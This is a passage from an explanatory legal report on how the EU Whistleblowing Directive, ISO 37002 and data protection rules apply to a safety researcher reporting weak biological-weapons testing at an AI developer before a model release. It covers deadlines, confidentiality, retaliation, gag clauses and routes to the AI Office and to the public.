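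Feedback means telling the whistleblower what action the company has taken or plans to take, and why. Planned action counts, so the investigation can still be under way after three months. The company could write, for example, that it has asked an outside laboratory to repeat the biological tests because its own logs were incomplete, and that it expects results in February. "We take all reports seriously" would not be enough, because it gives neither an action nor a reason.

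Feedback does not have to satisfy the whistleblower. If the company tells her that it closed the case because the tests met its internal policy, that counts as feedback, even if she thinks the policy is the problem. Recital 57 says companies should tell whistleblowers the outcome of an investigation in all cases, but Article 9 contains no such duty and no deadline for it. Public authorities must communicate the final outcome. They can also take up to six months to give feedback in duly justified cases, an extension that companies do not get.

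Suppose the safety researcher from the earlier example sends her report on Tuesday 1 September 2026. The company has until 8 September to acknowledge it. If it does so on 3 September, it owes her feedback by 3 December. If it never acknowledges the report, the three months run from the end of the seven-day period, so it owes her feedback by 8 December. Staying silent gains the company five days here, at the price of breaching the duty to acknowledge. (8 December is a public holiday in Italy and Spain, among other countries, and national rules on counting time may move the deadline to the next working day.)

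The Directive does not clearly set the feedback deadline when a company acknowledges a report late. If an employee reports on 1 September and the company acknowledges the report on 20 September, three months from the acknowledgment would be 20 December. Counting this way would let a company extend its own deadline by being slow. Feedback is probably still due by 8 December, three months after the seven-day acknowledgment period ended, because the company sent no acknowledgment within that period. A careful handler would work to the earlier date.

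### ISO's four steps and triage

Under ISO 37002, assessing a report includes triage, which ISO defines as a first look to categorise the report, take preliminary measures, set its priority and assign it to someone. The handler can consider how likely the wrongdoing is to harm staff, the organisation or outsiders, including the public, and how severe that harm would be. The harm may be human, environmental, financial or reputational.

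The definition of triage does not give a formula for combining likelihood and severity. This matters for AI developers because some of the worst outcomes their staff worry about are also unlikely. A report about biological weapons may come first if the handler multiplies probability by harm, but it may come after reports about expense claims if the handler sorts mainly by likelihood.

The table sets ISO's four steps for handling a case beside the Directive's deadlines, using the report that the company acknowledged on 3 September.

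| ISO 37002 step | What the company does | Timing under the Directive | In the example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Receive | Takes in the report | Acknowledgment within seven days | Due by 8 September, sent on 3 September |
| Assess | Triages the report and considers the risk of harm to the whistleblower | No separate deadline | The handler chooses |
| Address | Investigates, deals with any wrongdoing and protects the people involved | Feedback within three months, even if the work is unfinished | Due by 3 December |
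| Conclude | Closes the case | No deadline | Possibly well into 2027 |

The Directive sets the same deadlines for every report, whether it concerns a padded invoice or a dangerous model. The introduction to ISO 37002 calls for reports to be dealt with "in a proper and timely manner" but gives no number of days, and triage lets the company decide which reports are most urgent. A company can easily use both by setting the order of work through triage and meeting the Directive's deadlines for every report.

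### A report two weeks before a release

Suppose the company plans to release the model on 15 September, two weeks after the researcher's report. Suppose also that her concern is about a breach the Directive covers, since otherwise its deadlines would not apply.

The company must acknowledge the report by 8 September, the only deadline before the model's release. It must give feedback by 3 December, more than eleven weeks after the release. The Directive does not require the company to postpone the release while it looks into the report.

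She has two arguments for a faster response. Article 9(1)(f) requires feedback within "a reasonable timeframe", with three months as the maximum, so feedback on a warning about a 15 September release is arguably due before that date. A handler who knew the date and left the report in a queue would also find it hard to claim diligent follow-up. Both arguments seem sound, but a court would almost certainly hear them after the release. She can go to an authority on the first day instead of waiting for her employer, though authorities also have seven days to acknowledge a report and at least three months to give feedback.

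ISO's triage would help more in those two weeks. A handler following the guideline would look at the report early, see that the possible harm includes mass casualties, and prioritise it. The preliminary measures could include saving the test logs, keeping anyone who approved the tests away from the case, and asking the executive in charge to hold the release. ISO also defines an investigation as a way to establish whether wrongdoing has occurred or "is likely to occur", so the handler could investigate before the model caused harm.

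Triage is less reliable in this case, however, because the handler's only evidence about likelihood may be the tests that the researcher says were too weak to reveal the danger. If he marks the report as low priority because the model passed them, he has assumed that she is wrong. Even a correct triage decision only sets priorities. Unless the company has given someone the authority to stop a launch on the strength of a report, the handler can only ask for it to be stopped.

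Two weeks is also less time than companies usually need to close a case. NAVEX, which sells hotline and case-management software, publishes the largest data set. Its *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations received in 2025. The median time to close a case was 28 days, up from 21 the year before. Even reports of an imminent threat to people, animals or property took a median of 16 days. For organisations headquartered in Europe, the overall median was 51 days, according to NAVEX's *Regional Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report* (2026).

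A full investigation before 15 September is therefore unlikely, and the company has to decide whether to delay the release until it knows more. Neither document includes guidance on that decision. A developer could adopt its own rule that the handler triages any report about an upcoming release within one working day, and that someone with the power to postpone the launch decides in writing, before the launch, whether to do so. The whistleblower should also receive that decision, with reasons, before the launch. California requires the largest AI developers to give whistleblowers monthly updates, but that would not guarantee her an answer in time either.

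### Whether companies answer and act on reports

Most companies seem to reply when someone uses their hotline. Soltes (2018), in *The Difficulty of Being Good*, tested this by sending four inquiries about possible misconduct to nearly 250 firms. Two were about manipulated accounts and bribery, and two were about harassment and discrimination. One firm in five had at least one obstacle to reporting, such as a disconnected phone line or an email address that bounced. But more than 90% of firms responded in a timely manner, which counts against the view that hotlines are mostly for show.

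A company in Europe could acknowledge every report on time and still fail in its duty to follow up if nobody investigates. Soltes quotes a forensic audit manager at ADT, a US security company, who wrote that before 2014 nobody adequately investigated the more than 100 allegations of fraud its hotline received each year. More than seven calls over two years had pointed to a scheme that cost the company over $100,000, and the manager thought that investigating the first call might have kept the loss to $7,000.

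At the median organisation in NAVEX's data, investigators substantiated 44% of the reports on which they reached a finding. For reports of retaliation, the overall rate was only 16%. At 8% of organisations, the median case took 100 days or more to close, longer than the 93 days between 1 September and 3 December in the example. A company that slow would often have to give feedback on unfinished cases, which the Directive allows.

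These numbers have limitations. They come from NAVEX's customers, who have at least paid for a system, and a closed case is not always resolved. NAVEX warns that a case closed on the day it arrives has often moved to another department, where it is still under investigation. The data also cover few situations like the researcher's, since workplace conduct is the largest category of reports.

Small AI companies may have little practice at handling reports. Organisations based in Europe received a median of 0.77 reports per 100 employees in 2025, according to NAVEX. At that rate, a Dublin subsidiary with 60 staff would get about one report every two years, so its handler could well have no experience when the first urgent report arrives.

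There is better evidence from the United States that internal reports do some good. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) used NAVEX data to analyse nearly two million reports to more than 1,000 listed US firms. More than half (54.9%) were about human resources issues, and only 0.7% were about accounting, the subject for which US law had required the channels. Firms with more reports later had fewer and smaller government fines and fewer material lawsuits.

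CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018) gives the size of the effect for an earlier version of the study, which covered over 900 companies. A one-standard-deviation increase in use of an internal reporting system, a fairly ordinary difference between companies, was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and 20.4% less in settlements. The researchers found no sign that heavier internal use led to more reports to regulators.

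These are correlations, and good management could explain part of them. In a subsample of large firms, those with weaker corporate governance used their systems less, and such firms might get into more legal trouble anyway. Still, the results don't fit well with the common fear that many reports mean a badly run company, and a developer's board should probably worry more if its channel receives none.

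Surveys of European companies are less informative about outcomes because the companies assess themselves. For *Whistleblowing Report 2021*, Hauser, Bretti-Rainalter and Blumer (2021) surveyed 1,239 companies in Germany, France, the UK and Switzerland before most national laws under the Directive existed. More than 60% had a channel, and those companies judged about half of their reports to be relevant and substantial. A later edition covered 2,200 companies in those countries, Italy, Spain and the United States. According to EQS Group's *4 in 10 companies exposed to misconduct in their organization* (2025), 63% had an internal channel. Those with a channel judged 61% of reports, from inside and outside the company, to be relevant and 10% to be abusive.

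The two surveys covered different countries, some of them outside the EU, so the small change in the share of companies with a channel does not show that the Directive had no effect. EQS, which worked on both editions, also sells whistleblowing software. The low share of abusive reports suggests that a handler can read every report properly without wasting much time on malicious ones. Neither set of headline results gives the share of whistleblowers who received feedback within three months, which would be the most useful figure for judging Article 9.

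The *Needs Analysis* published in 2026 by VoiceGuard, an EU-funded project, draws on interviews with 16 whistleblowers in six countries and focus groups with 32 professionals, such as lawyers, psychologists and judges. Most of the whistleblowers said they had received no acknowledgment, or no active follow-up communication, from the internal and external channels they used. VoiceGuard calls this a "black hole". Half of the whistleblowers had reported through more than one channel, often because the first report produced no result.

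Luxembourg was the exception. Four of the five whistleblowers there (80%) felt their report was handled professionally, and all five saw concrete changes as a result. In the other four countries surveyed, only one person (12.5%) felt their report was handled professionally, and 25% saw changes. VoiceGuard concludes that effective protection is possible and that the failures elsewhere come from local culture and implementation.

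Five people are too few to support a firm conclusion. Only 12 to 14 people answered the questionnaire in total, and a single different answer in Luxembourg would have moved its result by 20 percentage points. VoiceGuard acknowledges that the sample is not representative, that people with bad or unresolved experiences were more likely to take part, and that some may have misremembered events. It also failed to assemble a focus group in Luxembourg, so no local professionals checked the favourable accounts. All five whistleblowers there had reported internally, whereas those in Bulgaria and Spain, and most in the Czech Republic, had gone to an authority or the public because they distrusted internal channels. The contrast may therefore reflect differences between employers, or between people who trust their employer and people who don't, as much as differences between countries.

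The interviews are better evidence of what goes wrong than of how often it does. Keeping whistleblowers informed did little to reduce their disillusionment if they saw nothing change. A company can therefore meet the Directive's three-month limit with a well-written letter and still lose the whistleblower's trust.

The EESC also found that the Directive had generally strengthened reporting channels, but that major gaps remained in practice. It consulted 84 organisations, 67 of them through visits or online meetings in five countries, according to the technical annex, EESC's *Evaluation of the Whistleblower Protection Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2026). Business and employer groups returned only four of the 40 questionnaires, so the questionnaires provide little evidence of how companies see their own channels.

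A company that misses the deadlines may face few consequences. Article 23 of the Directive requires penalties for hindering a report, retaliating, bringing vexatious proceedings and revealing a whistleblower's identity. It does not mention late feedback, though a company that ignores a report altogether might count as hindering it. National laws can go further, but authorities rarely impose the penalties in these laws, which range from €15 to €1 million, according to a Transparency International review summarised in *Six Years, Three Reports, One Verdict* (Nowers, 2026).

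## Confidentiality, personal data and records

A handler can rarely check a report without asking other people about it, and each question may reveal who made the report. Article 16 of the EU Whistleblowing Directive limits who may learn the whistleblower's identity. Article 17 covers the personal data in a report, and Article 18 covers the records a company must keep.

### Who may know the whistleblower's identity

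Under Article 16(1), only the staff authorised to receive or follow up reports may know who the whistleblower is, unless she explicitly consents to wider disclosure. Even the chief executive has no right to her name without being one of those staff. The rule also covers any other information that could reveal her identity, such as a job title or the date of a meeting. Recital 82 describes this confidentiality as an essential way to prevent retaliation, since a manager cannot easily punish a whistleblower whose identity he doesn't know.

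A company or authority may reveal a whistleblower's identity without consent only if EU or national law requires it in an investigation by a national authority or in court proceedings, and only as far as is necessary and proportionate. Protecting the accused person's right to a defence can be a reason. The company or authority must warn the whistleblower first, unless the warning would jeopardise the investigation or proceedings. A public authority must also give the whistleblower its reasons in writing.

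The exception does not cover a company's own investigation. A handler who cannot continue the investigation without naming the whistleblower needs her consent, however serious the danger.

According to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, German law extends confidentiality beyond the reporter to anyone the report accuses or mentions. Only the people who receive reports or follow up on them, and those who help them do so, may know any of these identities. An outside expert on biological tests could probably count as a helper.

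French law strictly limits how companies in a group share whistleblowing reports. *Délibération no 2023-064 du 6 juillet 2023* (2023), a non-binding standard for reporting channels from the French data protection authority (CNIL), explains that a company cannot forward a report that may also concern another company in the group. It can only suggest that the whistleblower report to the other company herself. The European Commission's letter on groups, by contrast, lets the local handler forward a report with the whistleblower's permission. Under the French rule, a researcher at the Paris subsidiary of a US developer may have to report twice. Any personal data that the subsidiary sends to California also needs a legal basis for leaving the EU, such as standard contractual clauses.

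### Confidential and anonymous reports

Data protection authorities have given different advice on whether organisations should prefer confidential reports, in which the handler knows the whistleblower's name, or anonymous ones. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, advised them in its *Guidelines on processing personal information within a whistleblowing procedure* (2016) that reports should in principle not be anonymous, because a known whistleblower is easier to protect and question, and to discourage abuse. France's CNIL recommends that channels allow anonymous reports, and suggests handling later questions through an email address or post office box that does not reveal the whistleblower's name.

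CNIL treats a report as anonymous if the whistleblower chose to withhold her identity, even if an investigator could work it out. Companies should not try to identify her unless the law requires it or she consents. CNIL also strongly advises them against technical methods that would let them identify her, such as using cookies or collecting IP addresses. An anonymous report can contain personal data about the whistleblower because someone could still identify her, and data protection law then applies to it.

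### The accused person's data rights

Article 17 requires companies to handle personal data in line with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). A report usually contains data about the accused person, who can use GDPR rights to ask for a copy of the data and any available information about its source. On its own, the right to know the source would entitle the accused person to the whistleblower's name.

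The company must also tell the person named in a report that it holds his data, normally within a month. If the safety researcher's report of 1 September named the head of testing, the company would have to notify him by 1 October, two months before it had to give her any feedback. CNIL accepts a delay if the notice would seriously compromise the investigation, for example because he might destroy evidence. The company must send the notice once that risk has passed, without identifying the whistleblower.

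Article 16 of the Directive should prevail over a data request for the whistleblower's name, because such a request is not an official investigation or a court case. The GDPR also limits the right to a copy of one's personal data where providing it would harm other people's rights. Under Recital 84 of the Directive, member states should restrict the accused person's data rights where necessary to stop attempts to identify a whistleblower or obstruct an investigation.

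Deleting a whistleblower's name may not be enough to hide their identity. The EDPS gives the example of an accused employee who asks an EU institution for everything it holds on him. Much of this is in the whistleblower's testimony, which describes events that would identify the whistleblower even without a name. The EDPS advises the institution to defer the release. CNIL adds that protecting others cannot justify withholding all the information the GDPR entitles an accused person to. A company could give an accused head of testing a summary, in its own words, of the allegation and the data it holds on them.

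A refusal also needs reasons specific to the case. Hülsberg (2020) discusses a 2018 judgment in which the Regional Labour Court of Baden-Württemberg in Germany held that an employer could not refuse access simply by citing a general interest in protecting whistleblowers. The later Directive strengthens the employer's position, but a standard refusal letter would still be risky.

Article 17 also bars companies from collecting personal data that is clearly irrelevant to a report. If they collect it by accident, they must delete it without undue delay. In another EDPS example, a whistleblower attaches a list of 200 hotel guests to prove that one person was at the hotel, and the institution makes no further use of the other 199 names. At an AI developer, the researcher might attach a month of team chats to prove that someone sent one message. The handler should delete a colleague's remarks about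 his health but keep the test logs, since Article 17 gives no reason to delete technical data that identifies nobody.

The accused person cannot use the right to correct personal data to rewrite the report. CNIL's standard allows corrections of facts that the company can verify, but the original text must remain.

The same standard covers channels that go beyond what the law requires, such as one for breaches of a company's ethics code. People named in a report to a purely voluntary channel may object to the use of their data, though the company can refuse on compelling grounds. If someone reports in good faith and the report falls outside the channel's scope, CNIL expects the company to give the same confidentiality and protection from retaliation. This could help a researcher in Paris whose concern involves no breach of the law. A company may depart from the standard if it justifies and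 documents its reasons.

### Records and retention periods

Under Article 18, companies must keep a record of every report, including those the handler dismisses. According to recital 86, every report should be retrievable and usable as evidence where appropriate. For oral reports, the permitted type of record depends on how the whistleblower made the report.

| How the whistleblower reports | What the company may keep | Does Article 18 require consent? |
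| --- | --- | --- |
| Recorded telephone line or voice message | The recording, or a complete and accurate transcript | Yes |
| Unrecorded telephone line | Accurate minutes by the handler | No |
| Meeting | A recording, or accurate minutes | Yes |

The company must offer the whistleblower the chance to check, correct and sign any transcript or minutes. This is especially useful for technical reports. If the handler writes that the model failed a test when the whistleblower said the test failed to run, the investigator will look for the wrong problem. Minutes are also safer to circulate than a recording, because colleagues may recognise the whistleblower's voice.

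CNIL recommends that the acknowledgment of a report state the date and time and list the information and attachments the whistleblower sent. She then has her own proof of what the company knew and when.

The Directive sets no fixed retention period. A company may store a report for no longer than is necessary and proportionate to comply with the Directive or other laws, and national laws apply this very differently:

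- **Germany:** under section 11 of the *Gesetz für einen besseren Schutz hinweisgebender Personen* (2023), the company deletes its documentation three years after the procedure ends. It may keep it longer if the law makes that necessary and proportionate.
- **France:** there is no fixed period. The company may keep the data in its active files until it decides what to do about the report, and then archive it for as long as is strictly proportionate. If disciplinary or court proceedings follow, it may keep the data until they end.
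- **Spain:** the law uses two sets of files. The data protection authority, the AEPD, explained the design when the law was still a draft, and the final law kept it. Data stays in the reporting system only while the company decides whether to investigate, for three months at most. A separate register with narrower access may hold data for up to ten years.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) is stricter with EU institutions, which should usually delete personal data within two months of the preliminary assessment if they do not pursue a report. The EDPS considered five years too long to keep data from a report that the EU's anti-fraud office had declined to investigate.

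Short retention periods protect people from having a mistaken accusation on file for years. But a warning about a model may look mistaken at first and prove right much later. If the German company closed the researcher's case in January 2027, it would normally delete the file in January 2030, perhaps while customers were still using the model. If an accident happened after that, the board would have no record of the warning.

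CNIL lets companies keep anonymised data indefinitely, so a developer could preserve the technical findings without the names. This works less well for small teams, because the findings themselves may show who was involved. The EDPS warns that even statistics combining the type of case with the whistleblower's nationality could identify someone in a small institution.

### ISO 37002 on documents and confidentiality

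Clause 7.5 of ISO 37002 has separate subclauses on creating and updating documents, controlling them, data protection and confidentiality. ISO's free preview shows only the headings of these subclauses. But ISO's management standards share common wording, and the shared section on "control of documented information" covers access, storage, changes, retention and disposal. A company following the guideline would probably set rules on each of these for its whistleblowing files.

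ISO 37002's free definitions count revealing a whistleblower's identity as a form of harm, and "detrimental conduct" includes failing to take reasonable care to prevent harm. A handler who carelessly left a report on a shared drive could therefore fall short of the guideline even if she meant no harm. The definitions also cover harm to a "perceived" whistleblower, such as a colleague whom managers wrongly suspect of reporting.

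### When only five people have seen the result

Suppose the researcher's report states that the model completed nine of the twelve steps in a biological weapons test. Only five people have seen that result: the researcher, two engineers, the head of testing and the executive who approved the release. The head of testing and the executive would probably rule each other out, since the report criticises their decisions, which leaves three suspects. If the researcher argued for stronger tests at a meeting in August, they could be almost certain who wrote the report.

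All five already know the figure, but the fact that someone reported it is confidential. Under Article 16, the handler therefore may not show the passage to the head of testing without the researcher's consent, even with her name removed.

Redaction could reduce the passage to a general statement that someone has doubts about the biological tests. This hides the figure and her writing style, but so few people could have such doubts that she can still be identified. A vague statement is also harder to investigate, and the head of testing cannot answer an allegation he does not understand. Article 22 of the Directive gives him the right to be heard and to access his file, so the company may be unable to discipline him on her evidence alone without exposing her.

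**Separate fact-finding** avoids part of this problem. The handler asks for the logs of every safety test on the model, finds the same weakness in them and questions all five people in the same way, including the researcher. Any later action can then be based on the logs. The timing may still expose her, because a review a week after she complained to her manager looks like a response to her. A developer could reduce that risk by auditing a sample of tests before every major release, whether or not anyone has reported a problem. Calling a special review "routine" would be a worse option, because staff who discovered the truth would have less reason to trust the channel.

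In a case about safety, the company may be able to act without proving that anyone did wrong. It can have an outside laboratory repeat the test, and it can delay the release if the result is bad. The laboratory does not need to know about the report, although the five may still wonder why the company ordered a second test.

**Access logs** can protect the researcher or expose her. The EDPS advises institutions to log who opens a whistleblowing file and to review the logs regularly. This helps to catch an executive who opens a file without permission, but only after he has read it. Logs of visits to the reporting site are dangerous because someone could use them to trace potential whistleblowers. This was possible at a public hospital in Perugia, Italy, whose firewall logged connections to the reporting app, according to a case summary republished by the EDPB, the board of Europe's data protection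 authorities. In 2022 the Italian authority fined the hospital and its software supplier €40,000 each for this and other failings.

An AI developer will also have logs of who opened the test results. If the researcher downloaded the results the night before she reported, anyone able to search the logs could identify her. The company cannot sensibly switch the logs off, because it needs them to protect its models and they may be evidence in the case. It could require the handler's approval for searches while the case is open, but a security engineer might already have noticed the download.

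A reporting system that the company's administrators cannot read keeps managers and IT staff from seeing the contents of reports. Bologna's airport lacked such a system. According to Enforcement Tracker, a database of data protection fines, people accessed the airport's reporting application without a secure connection, and the application did not encrypt whistleblowers' identities. The Italian data protection authority fined the airport €40,000 and its supplier €20,000. The blog datenschutz notizen reports that the authority expected encryption in transit and in storage, as well as a data protection impact assessment.

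An employer can also use a platform hosted elsewhere. WhistleblowingIT, a project of the social enterprise Whistleblowing Solutions and Transparency International Italia, runs one on servers with full-disk encryption and a segregated network. Disk encryption protects data if a disk is stolen, but an administrator of a running server may still be able to read the reports unless the system also encrypts each one with a key that only the handlers hold. Outside hosting by itself moves this access from the employer's administrators to the supplier's. The EDPS also advises keeping spare keys or passwords safe so that reports stay readable if a handler leaves, but anyone who holds a spare key could read the reports too.

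Encryption does not protect a report if a notification quoting it goes to the handler's ordinary company mailbox, or if a researcher writes the report on a work laptop that her employer monitors. She would be safer using her own device and network, though copying confidential test results onto that device could cause other problems.

A developer could also let more people see test results. If 40 safety staff could routinely read them, a figure quoted in a report would no longer narrow the possible reporters to five people. The developer may have good reason to restrict the details of a biological weapons test, however, so it might share the scores and keep the methods secret.

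None of these measures can guarantee secrecy in a group of five, and the handler should tell the researcher this before questioning anyone. He can show her the wording he plans to use, explain who will see it and ask which risks she accepts. If she refuses to let him use the figure, he can still start by examining the full set of logs or having an outsider repeat the test.

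## Protection from retaliation and the routes outside the company

If colleagues work out who made a report, the whistleblower has to rely on the ban on retaliation in the EU Whistleblowing Directive, which protects her only if she meets the conditions in Article 6.

### The conditions for protection

When she reports, the whistleblower must have reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and falls within the Directive's scope. She must also report internally, report externally or make a public disclosure that satisfies Article 15.

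A researcher who reports that staff skipped a legally required test keeps her protection even if it turns out that another team ran it, as long as her belief was reasonable at the time. Under Recital 32, her motives are irrelevant, even if she also wanted the head of testing's job. Older laws often required "good faith", which let employers attack the whistleblower's motives instead of answering her evidence. Government Accountability Project's *Raising the Floor*, a 2026 assessment of all 27 national laws, found that good-faith requirements have almost disappeared.

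The condition about scope is harder for a safety researcher to meet, because she can probably judge a biological test better than she can judge whether the AI Act required it. She should still be protected if she makes a reasonable mistake about the law. But if she writes in her report that no rule required a better test, she will struggle to argue later that she thought she was reporting a breach.

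Some courts are strict about which reporting routes qualify for protection. In February 2024 the labour court in Hamm, Germany, refused to protect allegations that an employee had raised in a meeting with the employer, because nobody had made a report through an internal or external channel (Heuking, 2026). *Neues Urteil*, a note by the law firm NJORD, covers a judgment that complaints made directly to management fall outside the whistleblower act.

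### Retaliation and the burden of proof

Article 19 prohibits every form of retaliation, including threats and attempts. Its examples include dismissal, demotion, bad references, blacklisting and psychiatric referrals. At an AI developer, a manager might move the researcher off safety testing, which would be a transfer of duties, or cancel her share options, which would be a financial loss. The company could retaliate against an outside tester by ending the contract early.

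Employers rarely admit to punishing someone for a report, so Article 21(5) shifts the burden of proof. The whistleblower must show that she reported and suffered a detriment. The court then presumes that the detriment was retaliation, and the employer must prove that it acted on duly justified grounds.

In *2 AZR 51/25* (2025), Germany's Federal Labour Court, the Bundesarbeitsgericht, ruled on a case that depended on the order of events. On 5 September 2023, a sales representative at a pharmaceutical distributor was with his manager when the manager signed a consent form on a tablet in place of a pharmacist. That evening the manager asked human resources to start dismissing the representative. The representative reported the signature on 8 September, and the company dismissed him on 27 September. He was still in his first six months, when German law gives little protection against ordinary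 dismissal, so he relied on the whistleblower act. He argued that his manager had sought the dismissal to pre-empt the report.

The court upheld the dismissal because it was not a reaction to the report. It held that the act protects people who have made a report, and that knowing about a breach is not enough. It read the Directive the same way, and thought the point so clear that it did not need to refer the question to the EU's Court of Justice.

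If a researcher in Munich tells her manager that she is considering using the internal channel and he begins to dismiss her, Germany's whistleblower act may not protect her, because she has not yet made a report. She would be safer reporting first and discussing it afterwards. The Government Accountability Project criticises similar limits in several national laws because they leave people unprotected while they gather evidence.

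Other parts of the judgment help whistleblowers. The employee only has to assert that the report caused the detriment, without giving details. The court also read the employer's "justified grounds" narrowly, in line with recital 93 of the Directive, so that they count only if the measure had no connection with the report. If a developer searched the researcher's laptop because she had reported, and found that she had once broken a rule on copying files, some national laws might let the company dismiss her for that. The German court's reading should make dismissal much harder, because the report led to the search.

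### Secrecy clauses and exit agreements

In May 2024, the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements that barred them from ever criticising the company and from revealing that the agreements existed. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares, and that it would drop the non-disparagement terms and release most former staff from them. In July, Anthropic said that some of its severance agreements had also contained non-disparagement terms and that it was removing them.

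Under Article 21(2) of the Directive, a whistleblower who follows its rules has not violated any restriction on disclosure, as long as she had reasonable grounds to believe that disclosing the information was necessary to reveal a breach. If the company sues her for defamation or for disclosing trade secrets, Article 21(7) lets her rely on the report to seek to have the case dismissed. Under Article 24, no agreement or condition of employment can waive or limit these rights, including an arbitration clause signed before the dispute.

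The agreement can still be valid for everything else. The table applies these rules to a former researcher in Paris who signed terms like OpenAI's.

| What she does | Can the company rely on the agreement? |
| --- | --- |
| Reports a suspected breach of the AI Act to the AI Office, with the relevant test results | No |
| Sends the AI Office the model's entire source code as well | Possibly, if she had no reason to think the code was necessary |
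| Gives a newspaper the same test results before telling any authority | Yes, unless one of the exceptions in Article 15 applies |
| Reports a danger that she knows breaks no law | The Directive does not prevent it |
| Criticises the company's safety culture in an interview | The Directive does not prevent it |

The company also may not cancel her shares because of the first report, since the ban on retaliation covers former workers.

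Under Article 21(3), a whistleblower is not liable for obtaining the documents she reports unless obtaining them was a crime in itself. Copying test results that she could open as part of her job should therefore be safe, even if her contract forbade it, but breaking into a colleague's account would probably not be. The Directive also leaves national rules on classified information and legal privilege in place. Both could matter at an AI developer, which may test a model for weapons risks with a government or ask its lawyers for a memo on whether the AI Act requires a certain test.

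Government Accountability Project puts national laws' compliance with its standard on gag clauses at 88.9%, one of the highest results in its assessment. But an unenforceable clause can still deter people from speaking. Someone with most of her savings in the company's shares may stay quiet rather than risk a court case over whether she was free to speak.

Article 23 requires penalties for hindering a report or attempting to do so. A contract that appears to forbid all reports might count as an attempt, though the Directive does not specify this. A developer can avoid the problem by exempting protected reports in every contract and exit agreement. Whistleblowers who knowingly report false information also face penalties.

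### Reporting to a national authority

Article 10 of the Directive lets people report externally without first reporting internally, but some national laws deny protection to those who do, according to Government Accountability Project. A researcher should therefore check the national statute before bypassing the company's channel.

Under Article 11, an authority that cannot deal with a breach must pass the report securely to one that can, and tell the whistleblower without delay. Such transfers could be common for AI reports, because the AI Office, rather than a national whistleblowing office, enforces the rules for general-purpose models. Member states may let authorities close reports that are clearly minor or that repeat earlier ones, and deal with serious breaches first when many reports arrive at once. Authorities that receive trade secrets may use them only as far as proper follow-up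 requires.

Ralf Kölbel of LMU Munich studied how Germany's federal external reporting office handled reports from July 2023 to December 2024, using its full case data, a random sample of 272 reports and interviews with case handlers. According to the Whistleblowing Monitor's *Empirical Study Reveals Limited Enforcement Impact for Federal External Whistleblowing Office*, the office received 2,212 reports and at first considered the conduct described in 63% of them potentially punishable, but forwarded only 342 cases to other authorities. Some of the rest may have turned out to be weak, but a whistleblower who goes to an authority hoping for faster action than her employer would take may be disappointed.

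German courts have also limited protection for people who take concerns outside the company. In April 2026 the EU Whistleblowing Monitor listed a German ruling on external reports as a cause for concern. It may be the regional labour court judgment covered in Arbeit und Arbeitsrecht's *Whistleblower Kündigung wegen öffentlicher Anzeige* (2026), about an employee dismissed over a public complaint. The court refused to apply the whistleblower act because he had used neither an internal nor an external reporting office. The act could have protected a public disclosure after an unsuccessful external report or in certain exceptional cases, but he had made no external report and claimed no exception.

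That result follows the Directive's structure fairly closely, so it is less alarming than if the whistleblower had reported to the right authority and lost. But it shows that a whistleblower has to choose the recipient carefully and plead any exception in court. Heuking sees a line of lower-court decisions that narrow the German act, including one from Lower Saxony in May 2026, but expects no reliable conclusions until the full reasoning is available or a highest court rules.

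### The AI Office's whistleblower tool

Since November 2025, anyone with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose AI models, or of other AI systems that the AI Office supervises, has been able to report to the Office online through the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. They can write in any official EU language, attach documents and stay anonymous while they answer questions through a secure inbox. Members of the public have to use a separate complaints form, which is not anonymous, according to the Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*.

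According to AIWI, three designated staff members receive all the reports and need the whistleblower's consent to share identifying information with third parties. The AI Office has promised the same confidentiality that the Directive requires of national authorities but not of EU bodies. AIWI finds the framework promising but cannot check how it works in practice. AIWI is also not wholly independent, because it advised the AI Office on the tool's policies.

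According to eucrim, the AI Office aims to confirm receipt of a report within seven working days and to tell the whistleblower within 14 working days whether it can handle the case. Feedback on its follow-up should come within three months, or six in exceptional circumstances. If the safety researcher had used the tool on 1 September 2026, two weeks before the planned release, the AI Office would have had until 21 September, six days after the release, to tell her whether the case was within its powers.

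The Directive has protected reports of AI Act breaches, including those to the AI Office, only since 2 August 2026. Some earlier reports may have qualified for protection on other grounds, such as product safety or data protection. AIWI argues that the whole AI Act is a product safety law, which would mean that the Directive covered it from the start.

The AI Office has invited a wider range of reports than the Directive protects. At the launch, it asked on the tool's website for information on possible violations of the AI Act and on "any other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust". The Commission now asks on its page for reports of "harmful practices or other violations" of the AI Act, wording that seems to treat harmful practices as a kind of violation. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, describes the tool as open to reports of harmful practices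 or suspected infringements, which sounds broader.

A researcher could reasonably take the original wording as an invitation to report a lawful but dangerous release. The AI Office might find her report useful, and AIWI expects the Office to assess concerns and reply even when no law has been broken. But an invitation on a website does not widen the Directive's scope. If her employer identified and dismissed her, she would still have to show that she reasonably believed she was reporting a breach. Anonymity may be her main protection for such a report, and it is weak if only five people have seen the test result.

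The Commission's page gives no figures on how many people have used the tool or what came of their reports. Publishing the number of reports each year, and the share that led to a request for information or a model evaluation, would help potential whistleblowers judge whether reporting is worth the risk.

### Going public

A company's silence on an internal report does not by itself let the whistleblower go to the press, because Article 15(1)(a) requires that an authority has also had the chance to act.

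Going through these channels can take many months. If the researcher reported internally on 1 September 2026 and heard nothing, the company's deadline to respond would be 8 December. If she then went to a national authority on 9 December, it would normally have until about 9 March 2027 to respond, or until June if the longer period was justified. If she had gone straight to the authority on 1 September, she might have been free to go public in early December, still long after the release.

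Article 15(1)(b) of the Directive has two exceptions for people who go public without first reporting to an authority and waiting for it to act. One covers cases where reporting to an authority would probably be dangerous or futile. Distrust of the employer alone does not meet this exception, because the worker could still report to the authority.

The other exception applies when "the breach may constitute an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest". It could fit well when a developer is about to publish a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) for anyone to download, because the developer cannot recall the copies. But the danger has to come from a breach, so the exception does not apply if the researcher believes that the release is catastrophic but entirely legal, however imminent the danger. It can apply if she reasonably believes that the release is illegal, even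 if she is wrong.

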